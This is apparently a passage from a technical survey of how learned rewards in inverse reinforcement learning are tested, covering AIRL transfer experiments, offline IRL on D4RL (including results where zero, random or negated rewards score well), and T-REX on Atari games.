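Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that if the true reward is state-only, any reward that produces the right policy under all dynamics must be state-only too. The three-state example supports this for rewards attached to actions. The general claim is too strong, because a shaping term computed from the actual next state leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

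### Random MDPs, a maze and an ant

AIRL's first transfer test uses random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. Any action in state 0 earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, while the state-action version learned a shaped reward. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and planned again with each learned reward. The state-only reward produced optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than random actions. This is their strongest evidence, because they could compare the learned reward directly with the true one, and because they used exact planning, so failed policy training is unlikely to explain the result.

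In the second test, a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal in a small two-dimensional maze. The way round is on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. GAIL's policy, moved to the new maze without further training, scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, the method with a discriminator for whole trajectories, scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one. A state-only reward is evidently not enough if the method can't learn the original task.

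For the third test, Fu and colleagues trained an ant to run and then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward averaged 130.3 over five runs, while one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. GAIL's transferred policy scored −58.8, and both versions of GAN-GCL scored about −44. The original ant ran sideways, but the disabled one turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, so the reward must have contained more than a description of the expert's gait.

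The gap between 130.3 and −58.8 overstates what the reward contributed, because the AIRL policy was trained on the new body and GAIL's was not. GAN-GCL is a fairer comparison in this respect, since new policies were also trained on its rewards, but it had done badly on the original ant too.

The form of the reward also made the learner's task easier. In the maze and ant tests, AIRL's g was a linear function of the agent's inputs, while h was a neural network. If this ant's inputs include its forward speed, as the standard ant's do, a linear g can represent "move forwards" with a single weight. AIRL found a useful reward among simple ones, but a more flexible g could have fitted many other features of the expert's gait.

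### Attempts to repeat the ant result

Adversarial training can make a reward hard to reuse even if the environment stays the same. The discriminator only has to correct the current policy, so the reward may stop penalising mistakes that earlier policies made. A new policy trained from scratch will make them again. Fu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

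In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) tested for this problem separately. Their method adjusts a state-only reward until a policy trained on it visits each state about as often as the expert does. They learned each reward from a single demonstration, then used it to train a new policy in the same environment. The new policies earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return on four locomotion tasks. An AIRL reward for HalfCheetah produced a return slightly below zero, and they didn't test AIRL's rewards on the other three tasks because AIRL had imitated the expert so poorly there.

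They then ran the disabled-ant test with the original code for the environment. f-IRL scored 141.1 and their version of maximum entropy IRL scored 145.5. They also ran AIRL but couldn't match the published score of 130.3, so their table uses the published number. The table also lists −29.9 for GAIL's transferred policy, but that is the earlier paper's score for the maze, not the ant.

Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt AIRL around soft actor-critic (SAC). It imitated experts well and could solve the changed maze, though its results varied a lot between runs. The maze results improved when a trained agent acted for up to 100 steps before the learner took over. The reward had not changed, so this points to a problem with exploration. The method failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suspects that the particular changes to the ant's legs may have made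 relearning easier in the original experiment, and recommends tests with more varied bodies.

Arnob also trained SAC on the true reward of the disabled ant and got an average return of 1,089, more than three times the 315.5 that TRPO had earned. Ni and colleagues trained their new policies with SAC, but their table lists the same 315.5 as the true-reward score. f-IRL's score of 141.1 is 45% of that figure, but 13% of what SAC earned on the true reward.

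In 2021, Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, repeated the maze test and changed the ant in two ways, by shortening its front legs and by doubling the length of all four. OPIRL keeps AIRL's discriminator but learns from stored experience, so it needs fewer steps in the simulator. These are the average returns after transfer:

| Method | Changed maze | Ant with short front legs | Ant with long legs |
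|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −44.4 | −9.1 | −42.8 |
| f-IRL | −120.0 | 463.1 | 554.4 |
| OPIRL | −14.4 | 621.9 | 2,024.1 |
| True reward | −8.4 | 729.9 | 5,419.4 |

OPIRL did best in all three tests, but how well it did depended on the change to the environment. It reached 85% of the true reward's score on the ant with short legs but only 37% on the ant with long legs, where its standard deviation across runs was 1,434.5. f-IRL did fairly well on the short-legged ant and very badly in the maze, so a researcher who ran only one of these tests would judge it very differently depending on which one they chose.

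AIRL's scores in this table are little evidence of whether its rewards transfer, because it had hardly learned anything that could transfer. With a budget of one million simulator steps, it had earned at most 57 on the standard ant, where the expert earned 4,875.

### Learning with one algorithm and retraining with another

Zhang and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons used AIRL unsuitably. They tested the reward learning and the later policy training separately. One version of AIRL trained its policy with SAC, and the other used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor of TRPO that also keeps policy updates small. They then trained new policies on each version's reward with either SAC or PPO.

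They tested all four combinations on five pairs of environments: three pairs of mazes, an ant that loses the use of some legs, and an ant whose legs double in length. Rewards learned with PPO and reused with SAC gave the best results in every case, close to those of SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly with either algorithm. Retraining with PPO on the PPO-learned reward came second in the simplest pair of mazes.

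In that last comparison, the reward was learned the same way both times, so the failure with PPO came from the policy training. A researcher who had retrained only with PPO might have blamed the reward.

The length of training in the earlier tests may matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL needed about nine million steps to learn the ant's reward and about four million to learn the maze's. Rewards taken from random points in training after that all transferred well, so the result didn't depend on stopping at a particular moment. The one-million-step budget in the OPIRL experiments was probably far too small for AIRL, but it is still a fair test of which method needs less simulation, one of that paper's main questions.

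It is less clear why SAC harms the learned reward. SAC adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. Zhang and colleagues show that if the learner gets this bonus and the expert did not, the learned reward must contain a term that offsets it. That term depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. But their derivation relies on this mismatch. In the original AIRL proof, both expert and learner receive the bonus, and the extra term disappears.

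Another possible cause is that AIRL's training signal, f − log π, already rewards randomness, so training with SAC would reward it twice. Arnob found that removing the −log π term greatly improved imitation, but the comparison used only one random seed. The experiments give good evidence that PPO learns more transferable rewards in these tasks, but they don't show which explanation is right.

### Rewards that fit only the demonstrated route

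A state-only reward can still fit the demonstrations too closely. In the maze, a learner might give high reward to points along the expert's route and low reward everywhere else. This reward explains the demonstrations well but gives the agent no reason to find a way round once a wall blocks the route.

BC-IRL, which Szot and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this kind of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues explain that maximum entropy methods try to make the reward high around the demonstrations, while BC-IRL adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better. Chen and colleagues, who developed PIRO, note that BC-IRL measures the mismatch by mean squared error and has no guarantee of stable training.

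The change of objective makes sense for transfer because it evaluates a reward by what an agent learns from it. If a reward is flat away from the expert's route, an agent that starts elsewhere learns little from it. But the objective can't distinguish between two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the training environment, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the three-state example.

### Watching the expert in several environments

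A tester can remove that ambiguity by swapping the actions and letting the learner watch the expert again. The expert now chooses b, which contradicts the reward that gives +1 for a. The tester thus uses the changed environment for training instead of saving it for the test.

For a noisy expert with a known level of noise, the general case is a matter of counting equations. The formulas that Chen and colleagues give for such an expert imply that

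r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where π is the expert's policy and V(s) is the total the expert can expect from state s, including a bonus for randomness. The demonstrations reveal π but not V. In one environment, any choice of V gives a reward that explains the expert, so an MDP with 16 states leaves 16 numbers undetermined. This is the freedom of reward shaping again.

With a second environment, the same reward has to satisfy the equation for both policies:

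log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γE₂[V₂(s′)].

With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 of these equations and 32 unknown values. If the two sets of dynamics differ enough, the equations determine V₁ and V₂ up to adding the same constant to both, which changes the reward by a constant. If the dynamics are too similar, many of the equations are redundant and the ambiguity remains.

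This approach has an important advantage over AIRL's restriction because the reward can depend on the action, so a learner could in principle recover a control cost. It also shows why the choice of environments matters, which is the subject of environment design for IRL. In one such method, by Villin and colleagues, the learner chooses the dynamics for each round.

Learning a reward from several environments requires someone to demonstrate the task again under each set of dynamics. This is easy with a synthetic expert, which the tester can retrain, but may be impossible with a human driver or a patient in a clinic. The tester also needs another environment for the final test, because one used to learn the reward can't show whether that reward works in new environments.

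### What a passed transfer test leaves open

A transfer test detects an error in the learned reward only if the error makes the agent act badly in the changed environment. In the corridor, a reward equal to the cell number passes if the tester adds cells in the west, since the goal is still at the east end, but fails if the goal moves to cell 1. Objectworld's random maps cover many arrangements of the same objects, but the maze and ant tests use one or two changes that the researchers picked by hand.

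The disabled ant is a weak test of the exact reward because an agent rewarded only for moving forwards, with no penalty for torque, could do well with two legs or four. To check whether the learner had recovered the control cost, a tester could make the ant so heavy that the control cost of any gait would exceed its reward for speed. The best policy under the standard Ant reward would then be to stand still, while an agent rewarded only for forward movement would keep trying to move.

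Some changes are so mild that even a copied policy might still work. Chen and colleagues learned a reward with PIRO in LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, and then trained a policy on this reward with random wind added. The craft landed successfully in most of the examples in their paper and failed in some. They show these attempts as pictures and report no scores. They also give no results for the original policy in the wind or for a new policy trained on the true reward, so it's unclear how much the learned reward helped.

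Their 7×7 grid gives more direct evidence about PIRO. The true reward in each cell is minus the distance to the target, and the state-only reward that PIRO learned closely resembled it. The expert's total reward was −9.24 and PIRO's was −8.48. But the grid is small enough to display both rewards side by side, and transfer tests are meant to replace that check in larger tasks.

A failed test is also ambiguous, since the new policy may have trained badly. The tester can train another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm, compare the two policies' scores, and measure how much *learned* reward each collects. If the policy trained on the true reward collects more learned reward than the new policy, the new policy's training must have missed a better policy, and its low score isn't good evidence against the learned reward. If the new policy collects plenty of learned reward but little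 true reward, the learned reward is at fault. This check needs no extra demonstrations, and it would have helped to explain the conflicting results on the disabled ant.

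## Why can a wrong reward score well on D4RL?

A transfer test needs a simulator in which the new policy can practise. A task such as treating patients may have no good simulator, and trial and error on real patients is unacceptable. Researchers therefore also study offline IRL, where the learner uses recordings and never acts. They often test it on D4RL, a collection of datasets recorded in simulated tasks. D4RL scores are easy to misread because, on several datasets, an agent trained on a reward of zero does about as well as one trained on the true reward.

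### What the datasets contain

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection of datasets because those in use at the time could not separate new algorithms from simple baselines. A typical task has about a million recorded steps for training, plus a simulator that the tester uses only to score the finished policy.

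The locomotion tasks use Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Each body has five datasets, which differ in who controlled it:

- **Random:** a policy with random initial weights.
- **Medium:** a policy whose training with SAC the researchers stopped partway.
- **Medium-replay:** everything the medium policy did during its training, including its early failures.
- **Medium-expert:** equal amounts of data from an expert and from a worse policy.
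- **Expert:** a fully trained policy.

In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to hammer in a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball. Each task comes with 25 human demonstrations, a larger set from a trained expert, and a "cloned" set, half of which comes from a policy that imitates the demonstrations.

In AntMaze, a four-legged ant has to reach a goal in a maze, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Many of the recorded journeys lead somewhere else. If one goes from A to B and another from B to C, the learner has to join them to get from A to C, because copying either one alone isn't enough.

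D4RL reports a normalised score, where R is the policy's true return:

score = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random).

If a random hopper earns a return of almost nothing and the expert earns 3,500, a hopper that only balances on the spot earns about 1,000 and scores 29. A policy that beats the reference expert scores more than 100.

The original datasets depend on unmaintained versions of Gym and MuJoCo. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor format that stores the environment's settings, random seeds and software versions with each dataset so that others can regenerate it. The Minari library hosts 338 datasets, including a regenerated D4RL and new locomotion data from stronger experts. The new HalfCheetah expert earns 1.34 times as much reward as D4RL's, and the new Walker2d expert earns 1.49 times as much, so a score of 100 represents more reward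 in Minari than in D4RL.

Their baseline results show how little the reward can matter. On the three new hopper datasets, behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards, averages 95.4, while four offline algorithms that train on the true reward average between 94.5 and 96.1. Even the true reward adds almost nothing there, so these datasets can hardly show whether a learned reward is good. On one of the large AntMaze datasets, by contrast, cloning scores 20.0 and the best offline algorithm scores 86.7.

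### From a few expert runs to a score

The usual offline test of a learned reward goes as follows:

1. Choose one or a few expert runs. Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, take the run with the highest true return in each dataset.
2. Delete the true rewards from the whole dataset.
3. Learn a reward from the expert runs, sometimes with help from the unlabelled data.
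4. Label every step in the dataset with the learned reward.
5. Train a policy on the labelled data with an offline algorithm.
6. Run the policy in the simulator and report its true return, usually as a normalised score.

The fifth step differs from ordinary policy training in one important way. An agent that can't act never finds out what an unrecorded action would have done. If it overestimates the value of such an action, nothing corrects the error, and the policy may come to prefer that action. Offline algorithms therefore use some form of pessimism about whatever the data don't cover. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for instance, estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action and adds this penalty to its training loss:

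α (log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)),

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over all possible actions b. The first term pushes down the values of all actions, especially those with high values, and the second pushes the recorded action's value back up. Other algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour instead.

### Three offline IRL methods

Offline ML-IRL (2023) uses the dataset in place of the missing simulator. According to *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025), the method first learns a model of the environment's dynamics from the recorded transitions, then alternates between training a policy in that model and adjusting the reward to make the expert's actions more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from taking steps where the model is uncertain.

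Park's own method does without the model and the policy. It uses CQL to estimate Q for the current reward, then moves the reward towards

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b).

The last term is the discounted value of the next state for a noisy expert, so the formula gives the reward that would explain the current values. Without the conservative penalty, a Q that fitted the current reward perfectly would give back the same reward, and the method would learn nothing. The penalty changes the reward by raising the values of actions that are common in the recordings. If the dataset mixes expert and poor behaviour, the penalty favours the recorded actions of both.

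Park tested the learned reward by using it to train a new policy with SAC in the simulator. With a single expert run, BiCQL-ML beat cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on three of four locomotion tasks, while ValueDICE was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. With ten runs, ValueDICE came close on several tasks. Park gives learning curves but no table of scores. This test of the reward is stricter than the usual protocol, because SAC can leave the recorded states and exploit any errors in the reward there. But the comparison with cloning is uneven, because the new policy could train in the simulator and the clone could not.

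Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DistIRL, which learns a probability distribution over rewards for each state and action. They also give scores for Offline ML-IRL. These are average returns under the ordinary reward, with demonstrations from D4RL's medium-expert data:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 623 | 3,236 | 2,822 |
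| ValueDICE | 4,935 | 3,073 | 3,191 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 11,231 | 3,347 | 4,201 |
| DistIRL | 7,779 | 3,411 | 4,570 |
| Expert | 12,175 | 3,512 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL used additional data when it scored far higher than DistIRL on HalfCheetah. With the same amount of data, DistIRL reached 11,239. On Hopper, cloning already earns 92% of the expert's return, so the two IRL methods' scores there show little about how much their rewards contributed.

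### Training on rewards that are wrong

Cloning shows how far a learner can get without a reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) instead gave offline reinforcement learning algorithms uninformative or misleading rewards. In each of the 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, it replaced the reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward.

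They trained five algorithms on each version. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, while CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) are popular in practice. The decision transformer predicts which action would lead to a requested return and does not explicitly maximise anything. Each result is an average over ten random seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed. The table gives ATAC's normalised scores on some of the datasets, and the "Data" column gives the average score of the recorded behaviour.

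| Dataset | Data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
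| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards beat the true one and produce policies about twice as good as the one that generated the data. PSPI, however, scores between 88 and 93 there with the wrong rewards and 94.5 with the true one, and the decision transformer scores about 63 with any reward. On the expert datasets for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all five algorithms roughly match the expert with any of the wrong rewards.

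An IRL method that scored 92 on hopper-medium would therefore have shown nothing about its reward, since random numbers do just as well.

### Why staying inside the data can be enough

Suppose the only recordings from the five-cell corridor show an agent walking east from cell 3 to the goal in cell 5 and staying there. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything it hasn't seen. East is the only action recorded in these cells, so the learner goes east. It does so even when the reward is negated and it loses a point at every step in cell 5, because it expects every alternative to be worse.

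If the dataset also includes recordings of an agent that walks west, both directions are in the data and pessimism no longer favors one over the other. With a reward of zero, the learner has no reason to prefer either direction, and with the negated reward it goes west to avoid the goal.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it is given among policies that stay inside the data in the long run. They call the tendency to stay inside the data a survival instinct. Whether it produces good behaviour depends on the data. If every policy that stays inside the data earns a high true return, the reward the algorithm is given hardly matters. Data from an optimal expert are the extreme case, because the only way to stay inside them is to act as the expert did.

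The hopper-medium data come from a mediocre policy, so high scores on them need a different explanation. Recording stops when the hopper falls, so the longest runs have the highest returns. A pessimistic learner avoids falling because the data end there. It can outdo a clone because it plans ahead and picks the recorded actions that keep it upright, while the clone copies even the actions that come before a fall. The recorded hopper stayed up for 457 steps on average and the clone for 541. ATAC with a reward of zero stayed up for 999.7 out of 1,000.

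This differs from termination bias, which depends on the sign of the reward. Suppose the negated reward gives the hopper −3 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever returns −3/(1 − 0.99) = −300 points. An ordinary agent would fall over as soon as it could, because it values a finished episode at zero. But ATAC's settings let it value anything outside its data as low as twice the worst possible return, or −600 here, so it can still prefer to keep hopping.

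To get this effect, Li and colleagues had to remove the final step of every fall from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets before training on wrong rewards. Otherwise an agent could have fallen and still stayed within the behaviour recorded in the data.

### Where the reward mattered

Medium-replay data contain many good and bad ways of moving, like the corridor with recordings in both directions. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scores 101.5 with the true reward and between 48.1 and 77.2 with the wrong rewards. The edit to the data can't explain this drop, because ATAC still scores 99.4 with the true reward after the same edit.

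HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a learner can't score higher by making them last longer. Learners trained with the wrong rewards mostly do no better than cloning on this task. In the medium-expert data, a learner can stay close to the recorded behavior while running at very different speeds. ATAC scores between 41.0 and 46.4 on that data with the wrong rewards, and 91.5 with the true one.

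Other failures are harder to interpret. On hopper-expert, CQL scores 101.2 with the true reward and 0.7 with a reward of zero, but it also scores only 0.6 with the true reward on the edited data. The edit lowers IQL's score with the true reward from 110.3 to 24.3, and IQL does better than that with each of the three wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that these two algorithms become unstable without the signal that an episode has ended. Their low scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence about how much the reward matters.

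The researchers also used the true score to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be, separately for each dataset and each reward. Someone without the true reward might choose worse settings and get worse results from a wrong reward. But the researchers tuned the runs with the true reward in the same way, so the comparison between rewards is still fair.

The effect also appears outside locomotion. In 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards mostly matched or beat cloning. When the arm had to insert a peg, ATAC succeeded in 82% of trials with the true reward and in 83% to 92% with the wrong ones, while the clone succeeded in 58%. The researchers had changed these tasks so that an episode ends when the arm succeeds. They note that in the original version, where successful and failed episodes are equally long, the data would not generally favour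 good behaviour in this way.

They propose a measure of how much a dataset favours good behaviour:

bias = J* / (J* − J_wrong).

J* approximates the best possible return, and J_wrong is the algorithm's lowest true return across the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100, the estimate is 5 when J_wrong is 80 and 1.25 when J_wrong is 20. The estimate is infinite when J_wrong reaches J*, which happens for ATAC on hopper-expert and walker2d-expert.

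A low estimate from the formula doesn't guarantee that a dataset can be used to tell good rewards from bad. If we apply the formula to ATAC's normalised scores, with J* set to 100, we get about 12 for hopper-medium, 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium. The last number suggests that halfcheetah-medium depends heavily on the reward, but the true reward brought ATAC only to 51.2 there, eight points more than a reward of zero. The formula compares the wrong rewards' scores with that of the best possible policy, which a learner may be unable to find in data from a mediocre policy.

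### Rewarding closeness to a single run

A learned reward doesn't have to be as bad as random numbers to raise the same question. Dong and colleagues asked how simple a reward can be and still do well on D4RL. Their simplest rule gives each state a reward according to its distance from the nearest state in one expert run:

r(s) = −min distance(s, s_E), over all states s_E in the expert's run.

This reward has no explicit preference for speed and no penalty for torque, and it ignores the order in which the expert visited the states. The main comparison was with optimal transport, which pairs the states of two runs to minimize the total distance while using every expert state equally. An agent that stays near one expert state does well under the closeness rule but worse under optimal transport, because some of its states have to be paired with distant expert states.

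The researchers labelled 23 datasets with each reward and trained policies with IQL, over ten seeds. These are some of the normalised scores:

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Optimal transport | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.51 | 63.50 | 73.68 | 72.39 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 29.81 | 94.66 | 65.59 | 86.96 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 52.30 | 103.67 | 105.45 | 82.67 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.40 | 47.49 | 43.46 | 45.03 |
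| AntMaze, average of six | 17.21 | 65.05 | 64.19 | 67.31 |

On hopper-medium-replay, rewarding closeness to one run gets 92% of the true reward's score and easily beats optimal transport. On hopper-medium, both substitutes beat the true reward, as the wrong rewards did with ATAC. In AntMaze, the closeness rule scores slightly higher than the true reward, perhaps because it gives the learner some guidance at every step, while the true reward is zero until the ant reaches the goal.

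With IQL, the closeness rule scored only 82.67 on hopper-medium-expert, against 103.67 for the true reward. The results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 37.7, so a few runs probably failed badly while the rest did well. When Dong and colleagues used another offline algorithm, ReBRAC, tuned for each reward, the closeness rule scored 107.94 and the true reward 107.0. The low score with IQL therefore probably came more from the policy training than from the reward.

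With ReBRAC, all the substitute rewards had nearly the same total score over the nine locomotion datasets, between 752 and 759, while the true reward had 796. HalfCheetah accounts for much of the gap. On halfcheetah-medium, the true reward scored 65.6 and the closeness rule 49.87. This may be partly because the demonstration, though the best run in the dataset, comes from a half-trained policy. Rewarding closeness to that run can only train the agent to move in the same way, while the true reward also increases with speed.

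The main tables don't show how much of the closeness rule's success came from the data, because they compare it with cloning and the true reward but not with a reward of zero. The wrong-reward experiments can't supply that comparison. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL scored at most 16.5 with a wrong reward, compared with 86.96 for the closeness rule. But IQL scored only 6.1 there with the true reward once the final steps of the falls were removed, so the low scores may have nothing to do with the reward.

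Dong and colleagues also tested their rewards without a dataset, in nine Meta-World tasks that the agent had to learn by practice, with two expert runs as a guide. The closeness rule never succeeded. Optimal transport succeeded in 44% of trials on average. A version of the closeness rule that compares each step only with the corresponding stage of the expert's run, with some smoothing, succeeded in 49%. The researchers explain that the plain rule gives high rewards to an agent that stays near the expert's starting position and makes no progress.

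The two experiments used different tasks and learning algorithms, so they aren't directly comparable. But their results are consistent with the recordings supplying something the reward lacked. An agent confined to recordings of walking ants and hopping hoppers has fewer chances to stand still near the expert's first state. In the offline tests, the rule's average score fell as the number of expert demonstrations rose from one to 20, because a state could then be close to any stage of any demonstration.

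### Measuring the gain over wrong rewards

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate what it gains from the reward from what it gains by staying inside the data. Offline IRL needs the same control. A tester would run the policy training three times, with the learned reward, the true reward and a wrong one, and report

gain = (S_learned − S_wrong) / (S_true − S_wrong),

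where S is the score with each reward. A gain of 0 means that the learned reward was no more useful than a wrong one, and a gain of 1 means that it was as useful as the true reward.

On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scores 101.5 with the true reward and 77.2 with random rewards. A learned reward that scored 90 would look almost perfect on D4RL's scale, but its gain would be 0.53. On hopper-medium, a wrong reward scores higher than the true one, which makes the denominator negative, so ATAC can't be used to test a reward on that dataset. Of the datasets in the table above, halfcheetah-medium-expert has the largest gap between the true reward and the best wrong one, at 45 points.

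For S_wrong, the tester should take the better of the zero and random rewards. Using the worst wrong reward, as the bias estimate does, would make it too easy for a learned reward to look good. The three runs also have to use the same algorithm, amount of tuning and treatment of final steps. Otherwise the comparison becomes misleading, as the results for CQL and IQL on hopper-expert show.

A high gain would show that the reward helps the learner choose among recorded behaviours. The closeness rule might well produce a high gain on hopper-medium-replay, although it failed completely when the agent had to practise. To find out how well a reward works on unrecorded behaviour, a tester still has to train a policy with it in a simulator, as Park did.

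### Changing what the expert wants

Another way to make the reward matter is to change it so that good behaviour differs from the behaviour in the usual data. Wu and colleagues did this in three locomotion tasks, using rewards from earlier work on risk. When the half-cheetah runs faster than a set limit, each step carries a 10% chance of losing 70 points. Hopper and Walker2d risk losing 50 and 30 points respectively in the same way when they lean too far. The experts learned to avoid the worst outcomes instead of maximising the average, and the learners received ten runs from them.

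DistIRL is designed for such experts. Most IRL methods look for a reward under which the expert's *average* return is at least as high as the learner's. DistIRL compares the whole distribution of returns: for every threshold, the expert should be at least as likely as the learner to exceed it. It also trains a cautious policy, which by default concentrates on the worst 5% of outcomes. The average returns over five seeds were:

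| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

Offline ML-IRL, which did well under the ordinary reward, came last on all three tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its dynamics model, which was trained on extra data from agents that pursued the ordinary reward and so behaved very differently from the new experts. The same data had helped it on the standard tasks.

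The altered tasks are still an imperfect test of the reward. Cloning earned 80% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and 89% on Walker2d, because the clone copies the expert's caution. An agent that ignored the risk entirely could also get a higher average return than the cautious expert. The ordinary HalfCheetah expert in the same paper earns 12,175. If it kept that gait for 1,000 steps under the altered reward, it would lose about 7,000 points to penalties and finish with around 5,200, compared with the cautious expert's 3,540.

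Two other results are more direct evidence about the learned reward. On HalfCheetah, DistIRL's estimates of average return had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. In a 5×5 grid with two goals, one with an uncertain reward, DistIRL recovered both goals from ten demonstrations and identified which had the more uncertain reward. The expert had chosen the safer goal in nine of the ten. An expert who expected a smaller reward from the uncertain goal could behave the same way, so the result depends on assuming that the expert dislikes risk.

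A tester could combine the altered rewards with D4RL's more varied recordings. For example, the tester could give the learner demonstrations of a half-cheetah that keeps below the speed limit, label the medium-expert data with the inferred reward, and train a policy on the labeled data. Those data contain both slow and fast running, so an agent could no longer succeed just by staying close to the recorded behavior.

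## What can Atari games with ranked demonstrations show that imitation cannot?

In most of the tests so far, a learner that copies the expert well can match its return, so a high return is weak evidence that a learner has inferred the right reward. A tester can change this by giving the learner only poor demonstrations. A learner that just copies a poor player will play poorly, but one that has worked out what the player was trying to do can play better.

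The best-known test of this kind uses Atari games, which are console games such as Breakout and Space Invaders that researchers run in an emulator. The game score serves as the true reward, and the learner gets a set of demonstrations ranked from worse to better. Learners have beaten the best demonstration in most of these games. But in several of them, an agent rewarded with one point for every step it survives also beats the best demonstration.

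### Why Atari was hard for IRL

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) tried to extend AIRL from simulated robots to games. A standard Atari agent sees four frames of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for Humanoid. None of the pixel values is a ready-made feature, such as the distance to an object in Objectworld or forward speed in the locomotion tasks.

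The rewards are also less smooth, since a shot that misses its target by a pixel earns nothing. Demonstrations can seem to conflict, because an expert may dodge an obstacle by swerving left one time and right the next. A learner that gives both directions a similar reward may produce an agent that swerves a little each way and crashes.

Tucker and colleagues trained AIRL on eight games played by an expert, using networks suited to images. This version never did better than random play on Atari. They then trained the discriminator on many more of the learner's own steps, kept the mean and spread of the reward fixed, and in some versions compressed each frame into a short list of numbers. The improved versions came close to the expert in Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the agent learned to accelerate and stay on the road but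 not to avoid other cars. It scored some points, while the expert scored over 400.

Agents trained on the true score already beat humans in about 70% of Atari games, so weak reinforcement learning can't explain these results. Part of the problem was that the discriminator overfitted. With little training data, it memorised the demonstrations and often failed to recognise new games by the same expert.

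### How T-REX learns from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided adversarial training altogether. Most IRL methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. Their method, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. It works as follows:

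1. Train an agent on the true score with PPO, save copies of it at various points early in training, and record 12 full games by these copies.
2. Rank the games by their true scores, then hide the scores from the learner.
3. Cover the score and the number of remaining lives in every frame.
4. Cut a piece of 50 to 100 observations from each of two games, and record which piece came from the better game. Repeat this to get 6,000 pairs.
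5. Train a neural network to assign a reward to each observation, so that pieces from better games get higher totals.
6. Train a new agent with PPO on the learned reward for 50 million frames, and measure its true score.

The learner has no access to the demonstrator's actions. The fifth step is ordinary supervised learning and needs no planner or simulator, so the reward no longer changes while the agent trains on it.

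Let R(τ) be the sum of the learned rewards over a piece τ. The model's probability that piece τ₁ is better than piece τ₂ is

P(τ₁ better than τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)).

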